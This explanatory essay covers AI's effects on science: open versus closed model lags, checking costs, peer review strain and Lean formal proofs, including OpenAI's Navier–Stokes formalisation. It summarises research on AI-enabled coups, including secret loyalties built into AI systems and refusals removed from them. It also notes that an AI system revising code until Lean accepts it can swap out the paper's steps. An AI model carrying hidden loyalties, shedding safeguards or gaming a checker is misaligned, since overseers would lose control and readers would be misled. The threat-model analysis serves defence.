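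In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at three months and the gap at 7 points, using data from January 2023 onwards. An increase from 7 to 8 points between the midpoints of the two periods would make *a* − *d* about 0.08 a year. But the 90 percent confidence interval for the newer figure of 8 points runs from 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes the lag as roughly steady, at three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

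These measurements cannot give *a* and *d* separately, because a steady gap could come from reinvestment and copying that are both slow or both fast. The amount of computation used in training suggests that copying is fast. According to Epoch AI's data, xAI's closed model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, although Epoch calls that figure speculative. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth as many training operations. Capital spending is weaker evidence about *a*, because a company that doubles its budget gains nothing on a rival that does the same.

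The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies sometimes hold back their best models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model catches up four months after that, outsiders without access to closed models are seven months behind the company.

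### What limits the leader within months

Competition between AI companies works fastest. In Epoch's data for May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of one another, half the average gap between open and closed models. If one company turns a scientist away, she can usually get a model nearly as good from another. But competition doesn't give her access to systems that companies keep internal, and several companies could all favour the same national laboratories.

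Open models follow the leading systems after a delay that depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October 2026, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A commissioner can therefore count on a lead of several months in some areas, but would be unwise to plan on two years.

Slow experiments can make even a long head start less valuable. A team that can test only 60 battery materials a year gains little from receiving a list of 3,000 candidates four months early. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes an analysis that compares speeding up science with AI to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. The comparison fits drug trials better than mathematics, where the only slow step may be getting people to read the proof.

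Slow steps in development can also protect a company's lead. A drug company that finds a good molecule four months early may reach the market only four months early, after ten years of trials. But US patent law generally favours the first inventor to file, so those four months could decide who holds the patent on the drug for twenty years. The company would keep that patent even after losing exclusive use of the AI model it commissioned.

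### What limits the leader only over years

Cheaper computing helps researchers with few resources, but only after a delay. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. A biologist with one good computer can eventually run, for almost nothing, a model as capable as one a large company once kept for its best customers. But she still cannot run 10,000 agents at once, and lower prices also let the company run more agents for the same money.

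Over longer periods, most of the value of an innovation goes to the people who use it. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mainly to customers, through lower prices and better products. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains his estimate that the innovator gets about 7 percent of the value in the first year, and that this share then falls by about a fifth each year as competitors imitate or replace the product.

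If an innovation is worth $100 million a year to society, the innovator would earn $7 million from it in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million in the eleventh.

This is a strong argument against the idea that whoever discovers something with AI will keep most of the benefit, but a weaker one against concentration. Two percent of an enormous sum is still a fortune for one company, while the other 98 percent may be spread among millions of customers, none of whom gets enough to build a competing system. The share also varies widely between industries, and drug makers with strong patents may keep a large one.

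Nordhaus's figures also describe innovations that companies used commercially over many years. A company that keeps a discovery secret and uses it only to improve its own models has not yet passed on any of its value. Over a few months, competition and the speed of experiments are better guides than a fifty-year average.

### Could exclusive access bring political power?

So far the advantage has been commercial or scientific. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that much more capable AI could let a very small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Davidson, of the Forethought research institute, also answered questions about the argument on the AXRP podcast, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

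Nobody can take over a country alone. A general who attempts a coup needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do all of their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the army later buys. Or a few senior people could restrict to themselves the use of AI systems that are far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers.

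The last of these depends on an exclusive window, and even four months could be long enough if AI systems came to do most of the research that improves AI. If progress became twelve times as fast, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as four years do now. In the gap model, *a* would then be very large. With *a* = 3 and *d* = 0.6, the gap would more than triple in a year.

The best reason for doubt is that several companies have models of similar strength, so a group trying to seize power with one of them would face opponents who could use the others. Davidson's side can answer that small leads become large ones if progress speeds up enough, and that a government might merge the competing projects. Both are possible, but they are assumptions about the future, and Epoch's data show a fairly steady gap, with no sign yet of a leader pulling away.

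Physical limits also make it harder to seize power with AI. An AI system might design a new weapon in a day, but somebody would still have to build the factory, and many people would notice. Hacking and persuasion need no factory, so this limit offers less reassurance about them. People trying to seize power would also have to rely on AI systems that companies train to refuse to help. Whoever runs the training could remove the refusals, though probably not without the help or silence of some employees. Even then, the plotters would have to trust the system to hand power to them.

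The argument therefore shows how exclusive access could become politically dangerous, but not that today's access is. It is weakest in moving from a lead in AI to control of armed forces and a government. It is strongest on secret internal use, because courts and voters cannot respond to a capability they do not know exists. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that AI companies share their best systems with several parties and let auditors look for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy critical AI systems from more than one supplier.

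### Open models as a remedy

A scientist who runs a downloaded model keeps her own logs and does not depend on a provider. Other scientists can run the same version and check whether they get the same answers. An open model therefore weakens most of the advantages described above, though its developer still has the first months of use and the training records.

She will usually have to accept a weaker model. A model four months behind is probably good enough for routine data analysis, but it may be useless in a race to solve a famous problem, since the leader could finish before she starts. She also depends on somebody continuing to publish weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored highest among the open models in Epoch's May data, and an American laboratory may not want to rely on a Chinese company for its main research tool. The Energy Department's plan for its own open model would reduce that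 dependence.

The main objection to open models is that nobody can take the weights back once they are released. AISI considers releasing open models with dangerous capabilities, including strong hacking ability, a persistent and irreversible risk. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

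Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an earlier GLM model to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

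Papadatos is more convincing about hacking, at least while hospitals take months to install updates. His objection is much weaker for models that prove theorems or predict the properties of alloys. Developers could publish the weights of these specialised models and keep the most dangerous general ones closed. But the strongest scientific models are often general models, and skill at writing code helps with both physics and hacking.

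### Public computing as a remedy

An open model is of limited use to a university that can afford to run only one copy of it. Public supercomputers can provide the computing power to run more, and they need not be small by commercial standards. If each of the 100,000 Nvidia processors planned for Argonne's Solstice sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for current chips, the machine would need about 16 hours to perform as many operations as were used to train Kimi K2.5. It would need about 58 days to match the estimated number used to train Grok 4.

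These figures make training a model look easier than it is. Developers also use a lot of computing on experiments before the final training run, and they need good data and people who know how to train models. Argonne also could not give the whole machine to one model for two months without turning away the scientists who expect to use it. Still, the comparison suggests that governments could train a useful open model for science if they chose to, and that a shortage of processors would not be the only obstacle.

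Public ownership does not by itself spread the power to choose research questions. If the Energy Department reserves most of a machine for its national challenges, the department commissions most of the work, and a scientist with an unfashionable idea is no better off. She would benefit more if a fixed share of computing time were open to proposals on any subject, judged by people with no stake in the department's own projects.

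Computing time also cannot replace a private record of failed experiments. A university could have the same model and as many processors as a drug company and still lack the company's twenty years of test results. A government that supplies computing time can ask for the results in return, including the failed ones.

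## What it costs to check a result, and what goes unchecked

A scientist who has the model, the logs and every failed experiment still needs time to check a result. A check can take anywhere from less than a second to longer than her career.

### From a multiplication to a lifetime

The easiest results to check are in arithmetic. Someone can factor 10,403 by dividing it by each prime in order until the 26th, 101, divides it evenly. Anyone can then check the answer with one multiplication, 101 × 103. The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows enormously with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes almost at once. Finding those primes from their product by trying each prime in order would take more than 10⁹⁶ attempts. Better methods exist, but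 they still need years of processor time. The two factors are a *certificate* that the large number is not prime. A certificate is extra material that comes with a result and makes it easy to check.

A new algorithm can be almost as easy to check. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 grids of numbers, called matrices, takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. If the first matrix has a and b in its top row, and the second has f and h in its right-hand column, the top right entry of the product should be af + bh. Strassen's method computes it as a(f − h) + (a + b)h. Expanding the brackets gives af − ah + ah + bh, and the two middle terms cancel. Checking the other three entries takes a few more lines and completes the proof that the method is correct. Finding the method is much harder, because there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose seven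 such products and combine them, even using only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1. The proof doesn't show whether the method is faster on a real processor, so somebody still has to time it.

A long proof takes much more work to check, because the reader may have to learn new ideas before she can judge any step. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) points out that a major proof can take experts months to check. A physicist who read ten pages of OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof each working day would need 115 days to finish it. A computer can do much of the checking if somebody has written the proof in a formal language such as Lean.

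Repeating a simulation may take only an hour, but the simulation can give the same wrong answer every time. To allow for this, You and colleagues divide the cost of a check by a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how decisive the evidence is. Suppose a proof takes 400 hours to read and settles the matter, so its decisiveness is 1 and its effective cost is 400 hours. A simulation that takes 4 hours to repeat and has a decisiveness of 0.01 has the same effective cost (4 ÷ 0.01 = 400). The division is useful for comparing fields, but it shouldn't be taken literally, because if a simulation leaves out friction, 100 repetitions won't reveal the omission.

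A drug's long-term effect can be the hardest thing to check, because researchers have to wait for it to appear. Doctors began giving the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women in the 1940s, but researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. No expert could have observed those cancers in 1950, when the daughters were small children or not yet born.

### When checking is not cheaper

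Some quick tests can reject a wrong answer but cannot confirm a right one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from genetics. A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein begins with a start signal, ends with a stop signal and has no stop signal in between. A candidate can pass quick tests at both ends and still have a stop signal in the middle, so somebody has to read all of it to confirm that it qualifies.

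AI-written work also takes more effort to check because nobody learned anything by writing it. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a researcher who writes her own code is slower but understands it by the time she finishes. If an agent writes the code, she has to reconstruct that understanding afterwards, and if she skips a layer of the reasoning, she can miss an error that affects everything after it. As a result, the tasks she most wants to hand over are often the hardest to check.

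Expensive checks also limit what a laboratory gains from cheap ideas. With $10,000, it can generate and test 100 catalysts if each costs $1 to propose and $99 to test. It could test 101 if proposals were free, or 198 if tests cost half as much. *NOVA* (2026) derives the general result that, in a laboratory that tests every candidate, checking limits the rate of discovery when it costs far more than generating.

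*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) emphasises that each later user of a result may have to repeat the check. If 200 groups each spend ten hours checking a result before they build on it, they spend 2,000 hours. A certificate that took the author 50 hours to prepare and reduced each check to one hour would save 1,750 hours overall. But the author would do the extra 50 hours of work and other people would save the time, so she may not prepare one.

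### Which work gets checked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model which tasks people hand to AI and which results they check. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the model, a firm automates a task if using AI costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the result if human checking costs less than the most it is willing to pay. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share whose results firms can afford to check.

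Take a firm with ten tasks. Eight are worth automating, five are affordable to check, and four are both.

| Illustrative example | Affordable to check | Too costly to check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth automating | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Not worth automating | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The measurability gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The *unverified share* is the part of AI output that people use although checking it costs more than anyone will pay. Here it is four tasks in ten, or 0.4. The two figures differ because the firm still gives a person one task that it could afford to check. That task makes the gap smaller but doesn't reduce the unverified share. Half of the eight automated tasks go unchecked.

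The gap can be zero even when much of the AI's work goes unchecked. If five tasks were worth automating and five were affordable to check, but only two tasks were in both groups, the gap would be zero and the firm would still use AI on three tasks without checking them. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from the unchecked tasks and use the gap as a rough gauge.

One way to estimate the cost of a check is to multiply the expert's wage by the time until the truth comes out, then divide by her experience. If an expert earns $100 an hour, has an experience score of 4 and faces a 20-hour wait, the check costs $500. With an expert who has twice the experience, the same check would cost $250 if she earned the same wage, but $750 if she earned three times as much. A firm therefore can't always make checking affordable by hiring more experienced experts.

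Catalini and colleagues conclude from this that the gap will widen, because cheaper computing automates more tasks while people check about as fast as before. If all ten tasks became worth automating, the gap and the unverified share would both be 0.5. They also expect people to get worse at checking, because juniors become experts by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. Experts' corrections also become training data that help AI take over more of the work. Firms use the unchecked work anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage. The paper proposes making firms pay for that damage, training people on simulated cases, and building tools that reveal errors sooner.

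The widening gap follows almost directly from the assumption that computing lowers the cost of work but not the cost of human checking. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let AI do the checking at a falling price, but they assume the checker tends to miss the same errors as the AI it checks. They do not measure how often that happens. They also need to assume that simulated practice does not replace the experience juniors lose.

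Another assumption in the model is that firms use AI wherever it costs less than the wage, even if they can't check the result. But a drug company that expects lawsuits might give the task to a person instead. AI work also counts as productive in the model only if it has been checked, so a correct but unchecked proof contributes nothing. That is too harsh, since a physicist may get a good idea from such a proof.

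It can also be hard to decide which tasks are easy to check. Catalini and colleagues put protein folding among the easy ones, but independently checking a predicted structure may take months of laboratory work. They cite thalidomide as a drug whose long-term side effects nobody could check in time. However, the birth defects it caused were visible within months of the mothers taking it, so that failure had more to do with inadequate testing than with a long wait.

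### When a check is worth its price

A commissioner can work out how much to spend on a check, instead of taking B as given. She should check when the chance of an error, p, times the loss it would cause, L, exceeds the cost of the check, c:

p × L > c.

Suppose a company is about to spend $2 million on a pilot plant for a new battery material, and there is a 5 percent chance that the measurements behind it are wrong. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000, so if an independent laboratory charges $40,000 to repeat the measurements, the company should pay for it. If the chance of an error were 1 percent, the expected loss would be $20,000, and the company should not pay for the repeat.

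This assumes that the laboratory would catch every error. If it caught only 30 percent of them, the check would prevent an expected loss of $30,000 and would no longer be worth $40,000. An imperfect check can still be worth buying if it is cheap, so a laboratory might run ten quick tests on every result and reserve the expensive measurement for a few.

Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that publishes a wrong result might lose $100,000 from damage to its reputation, while the scientists who build on the result lose $5 million. If the chance of error is 2 percent, a check would be worth $2,000 to the company but $102,000 to the company and the scientists combined. A funder or journal that wants the check done may therefore have to pay for it or require it.

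People often don't know p, particularly for a new AI system. They can estimate it by checking a random sample.

### What a sample can find

If 1 percent of an AI system's results are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen results are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A team that checks 300 random results therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If a team finds no errors in 300 checks, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, it would need about 3,000 checks with no errors.

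The sample has to be random, because if the provider picks the 300 results, it can pick ones it has already tested. The checkers also have to recognise errors. If they notice only half of the errors, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78 percent.

Checking a random sample of results measures how reliable a system is but leaves most of the errors in place. If 100 of 10,000 results are wrong, checking 300 would find three errors on average and miss the other 97. This may be acceptable if the results are separate catalyst suggestions, because each bad one wastes a single experiment.

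A wrong result is much more dangerous if many others depend on it. Suppose only one of the 10,000 results is wrong, but 400 others rely on it. A random sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including that result, so the team would probably find no errors. They would correctly conclude that errors are rare, but 401 results would be in doubt.

The decision rule gives a better way to divide the effort. If an ordinary result has a 1 percent chance of containing an error that would cost $5,000, checking it is worth up to $50. If 400 other results rely on a result, an error in it could cost $2 million, and a check is worth up to $20,000 at the same error rate. Computer scientists have good reason to check the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis thoroughly, since hundreds of papers rely on that assumption. People may not know how important a result will become when they first see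 it, so someone has to keep track of which results rely on which and return to a result once others start to build on it.

### How much reviewers can handle

Peer review is the main check that most research gets before publication. A journal or conference chooses volunteer specialists to read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. The best recent figures on peer review come from AI research, because its leading conferences review full papers and publish their numbers.

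NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and Arbuzov and colleagues expect more than 60,000 for 2027.

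More submissions don't necessarily mean more work for each reviewer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) lists both numbers for ICLR and NeurIPS. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the main language-processing conferences, gives its own in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026).

| | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs, who oversee the reviews |
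|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 7,262 to 11,603 (+60%) | 8,950 to 18,325 (+105%) | 624 to 823 (+32%) |
| NeurIPS, 2024 to 2025 | 15,671 to 21,575 (+38%) | 13,640 to 20,518 (+50%) | 1,393 to 1,663 (+19%) |
| ACL Rolling Review, January to May 2026 | 10,518 to 17,087 (+62%) | 8,633 to 10,636 (+23%) | 1,415 to 1,424 (+1%) |

The number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers at ICLR and NeurIPS, but not at ACL Rolling Review. With three reviews per paper, the average load there would have risen from 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per reviewer. Part of the increase could be seasonal, but Reiter (2026), in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences*, puts the equivalent cycle in 2025 at only about 8,000 papers. To cope, ACL Rolling Review accepted less qualified reviewers and gave more work to authors with several submissions, which it admitted might make the reviews worse.

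Conferences may also be short of expertise even as their lists of reviewers grow. According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), each ICLR paper has received about four reviews since 2021, but the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers became less confident in their judgments. Short reviews can be good, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers checked less.

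Few conferences measure how long reviewers spend on a paper. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that NeurIPS used 184,000 expert hours in 2026, assuming two hours per review, which may be too low. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 88 percent of reviewers in that field spend more than two hours on a journal paper. An earlier survey, *Scientific sinkhole*, found a median of four hours for a first review. At four hours each, the NeurIPS total would be 368,000 hours. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports a median of eight hours across more than 100 evaluations for The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research papers.

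Journals have more potential reviewers than before but struggle to get them to accept invitations. The pool of reviewers on one large submission system grew by 54 percent between 2018 and 2025, according to Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning*. But reviewers accepted 22 percent of invitations in 2024, down from 43 percent in 2018, according to NISO's *New report highlights trends and challenges peer review* (2026). Editors now send about 4.5 invitations for each review they get.

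These figures don't measure how much of the pressure comes from AI. ICLR says much of the growth in machine-learning papers began before AI tools could do much of the research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that the counts don't prove that automation caused the growth or that any particular reviewer had more work.

### What reviewers catch

Even a reviewer with enough time may not verify much. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw deliberately inserted into a paper. NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two separate committees, in 2014 and 2021, and each time the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Acceptance is therefore a poor substitute for a check, though the disagreement need not mean that either committee missed errors, because reviewers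 also judge whether a paper is interesting.

You and colleagues therefore want reviewers to spend less time giving opinions and more time testing claims. Their paper defines *verification pressure* as the number of claims times the effective time needed to check each one, divided by the hours available. With 20,000 claims at 10 hours each and 100,000 hours available, the pressure is 2, so reviewers can check half the claims. If the number of claims doubles, they can check a quarter. They have to judge the rest by signs such as polished writing or a small improvement on a benchmark.

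In the same model, the correlation between a paper's score and its true quality falls as reviewers check less. If the error in their unchecked judgments has three times the variance of true quality, the correlation falls from 0.76 when they check half to 0.61 when they check a quarter. These figures are somewhat too high, because the formula averages a checked and an unchecked score for every paper. If reviewers fully checked some papers and judged the others without checking them, the correlations would be 0.63 and 0.55. Under either calculation, less checking means that authors' rewards depend less on whether their results are right and more on whether they look right.

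A proposal by You and colleagues would have each paper name one main claim and explain how to test it. Software would rerun the code and vary the random starting values, and experts would examine a smaller set of papers closely. Conferences would also audit a random sample of accepted papers and publish the findings. The audits are the best part of the plan because they would produce an estimate of the error rate, which peer review currently lacks. But they would deter careless authors less than You and colleagues hope. If a conference audits 2 percent of papers, the penalty for being caught has to be 49 times the gain from an undetected bad paper to deter an author, and You and colleagues want the audits to be corrective, not punitive.

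Conferences also can't use verification to decide which correct papers deserve attention. ICLR regards correctness as mostly objective but significance as a matter of the community's taste. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that authors first rank short summaries of one another's papers, and that only the top-ranked papers get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes a little over half the expert hours that reviewing takes today. That would leave more time for checking correctness, although an unsound paper with an attractive summary could displace a sound one. The simulation can't show how often that would happen, because it measures how well the selection matches readers' shared opinion, not whether the papers are correct.

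### Will checking get cheaper too?

Optimists reply that AI also makes results easier to check, even as it produces more of them. Software can rerun an analysis, compare a paper with its code and point a reviewer to a suspicious step. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 76.3 percent of the ICML reviewers who had used language models said they spent less time as a result, and 12.5 percent said they spent more. About three quarters thought their reviews were better.

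These are the reviewers' own impressions and do not show whether the reviewers found more errors. The same researchers ran a randomised experiment on the conference's rules for using language models, which measured scores, decisions and the quality of the reviews, but not hours worked or errors found. Both of those measures are needed, because a reviewer who finishes sooner may also miss more errors.

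The tools would have to improve quickly just to keep up. NeurIPS submissions grew by 42 percent in 2026, so if total reviewing hours stayed the same, the time needed for an equally good check would have to fall by 30 percent in a year. This is plausible for rerunning code but much less so for judging whether an experiment measured the right thing, and no software could have shortened the twenty years before the cancers caused by DES appeared.

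Researchers could settle part of the argument with a trial that puts known errors into papers, gives some reviewers an AI tool and others none, and records the hours each group spends and the errors it finds. Comparing the hours per error found would show whether the tool saves reviewers time. Repeating the trial every year with errors that current AI systems make would show whether the tools are keeping pace with those systems. Conferences would also have to record how many papers each reviewer takes on and which checks they do, since the present counts leave that out.

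Random audits would supply the other half of the evidence by measuring the error rate in a field's published papers. If that rate stayed level for several years while submissions kept growing, the optimists would have a strong case in that field. If it rose even though reviewers reported saving time, Catalini and colleagues would be closer to the truth.

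## Mathematical results and formal proof checking

AI companies mostly use the formal language Lean for proofs that a computer can check. Cook (2026) noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. AI systems can now write them, so a check that once took a team years can take less than a day. But the statement a computer has checked may differ from the claim people make in ordinary words.

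Mathematicians turned to formal proof after computers made some proofs too long to referee. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to work through well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians were uneasy about accepting the result. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in 2005, in a system called Coq. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not vouch for all the computer calculations. Hales then organised a project to write the whole proof formally, which his team finished in 2014.

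### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file begins with definitions. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one first defines a number n as even if there is a number k with n = k + k. One then writes the formal statement: for all numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even.

Somebody then has to supply a *proof object*, a record of every step in the reasoning. Here a = k + k for some k and b = m + m for some m. The record gives k + m as the number the definition requires and shows that (k + m) + (k + m) = a + b.

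A small program called the *kernel* checks this proof object and accepts it only if every step follows from Lean's rules of logic, an axiom or a result the kernel has already accepted. People rarely write proof objects by hand. They write short commands, or have an AI system write them, and other software turns the commands into a proof object. None of that software has to be reliable, because the kernel should reject any faulty object the software produces.

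A proof object is a certificate that others can check, just as they can check two factors of a large number by multiplying them. This check is reliable only if the kernel, the program that performs it, is correct. Other programmers have therefore written separate checkers for the same proof objects, and Lean's developers list a public benchmark of these checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena.

A Lean file can also contain gaps. The placeholder "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, and a user can add an axiom that assumes the very result to be proved. Both are easy to detect, because Lean gives a warning for "sorry" and can list every axiom a theorem depends on. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, allows submissions to use only three standard axioms. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one release of ten results met that standard,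 with no "sorry" and no added axioms in its main files.

### What acceptance shows

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Referees can rarely be that certain about a long proof. But acceptance does not show *statement fidelity*, meaning that the formal statement expresses the claim people care about. It also does not show whether the statement contains unnoticed assumptions, whether the proof in the code is the one in the paper, or whether anyone understands either proof.

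Suppose a bank wants a proof that its customers can never overdraw their accounts. A programmer defines the balance as deposits minus withdrawals and states that d − w ≥ 0 for all natural numbers d and w. Lean accepts a one-line proof. Yet a customer who deposits 3 and withdraws 5 owes the bank 2. The formal statement is true only because the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. If the programmer had used integers, 3 − 5 would have been −2 and the statement would have been false, so no valid proof could exist.

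Lean needs such conventions because every function in it has to return a value for every input. Lean also defines 1/0 as 0. These conventions don't lead to contradictions, because the usual rules carry extra conditions. The rule that (a − b) + b = a, for example, requires b to be no larger than a. But a reader who gives the minus sign its everyday meaning can misread a statement that uses it.

A convention can even assign a value to a number that does not exist. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook that defines a number as the least n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean defines the least element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so a translation of the definition compiles and produces 0. Lean will then accept proofs about this number,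 even though the textbook's definition does not describe any number.

Hidden assumptions can make a theorem apply to almost nothing. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair to a theorem about random changes over time, such as a gambler's gains in a fair game. In the correct version, the gain in each round becomes known only after the round, and its expected value beforehand is zero. The earlier code required the gain to be known before the round. A gain already known at that point equals its expected value, which is zero, so the earlier theorem was true but applied only to games in which nobody wins or loses anything.

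### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026 as a paper and a Lean formalisation. It used its GPT-6 Astra model to write and check the Lean proof, which took 17 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were in a dispute with OpenAI over credit, had published Lean files with their own preprints (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*).

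OpenAI's theorem is version C of the official problem, for a fluid that starts at rest and whose energy stays finite. The company says it has also proved version D. Neither version settles whether a blowup can happen without an outside force. The prize rules accept any of the four versions, but "Navier–Stokes is solved" suggests more than OpenAI proved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published claim was narrower than the announcement.

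Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees its correctness". This is reasonable for the theorem, if the formal statement is right, but not for the written proof, as a small experiment by Bastounis and colleagues shows. They gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. When they told the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

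The team then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and documented two places where they differ. One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, which solves the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a function on a *torus*, a square whose opposite edges join up, and N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorems in the code use m + 5, which makes them weaker because they require control of one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion.

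The extra derivative comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves of different frequencies and must show that the waves' contributions have a finite sum. With m + 4 derivatives, a wave of frequency k contributes at most about 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k is roughly proportional to k, so the total behaves like the sum of k × 1/k³ = 1/k² over all k, which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative to get a bound of 1/k⁴ per wave, which is stronger than necessary. The paper's estimate therefore looks correct if an earlier bound it relies on holds, but the kernel has not checked the estimate.

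The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two supposed solutions are the same. In the paper, OpenAI bounds an effect of the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two solutions. The bound in the Lean proof also depends on how steeply that difference varies. To reach its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof avoids that theorem and uses an easier case. Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare.

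Such differences are unsurprising if an AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, because that procedure does not test whether the code still follows the paper's reasoning. If a step in the paper is wrong, or just awkward to write in Lean, the system is more likely to get its code accepted by replacing that step.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem but the paper contains something else, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible and fits the pressure estimate well, but OpenAI thereby concedes the main point, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one of them.

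Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, call code *statement-faithful* if it establishes the author's claim, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's argument. If Hansen is right, OpenAI's code is statement-faithful to the main theorem but not argument-faithful to the paper. The theorem would then be true whatever mistakes the paper contains, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or use one of its lemmas would still have to referee it.

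A reader who only wants to know whether OpenAI solved the problem can make progress by comparing the formal statement and the definitions it uses with the official wording of version C, without reading the whole proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI translator can be faithful on every text. To translate a definition such as "the least n for which this equation has no solution", a translator has to determine whether that n exists. No program can do this for all equations, even if it could always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. This limit applies to a translator meant to handle every text, so people can still check a particular translation. A careful translator could also add "assume that such an n exists" to the formal statement, which would change the textbook's meaning but let readers see the change.

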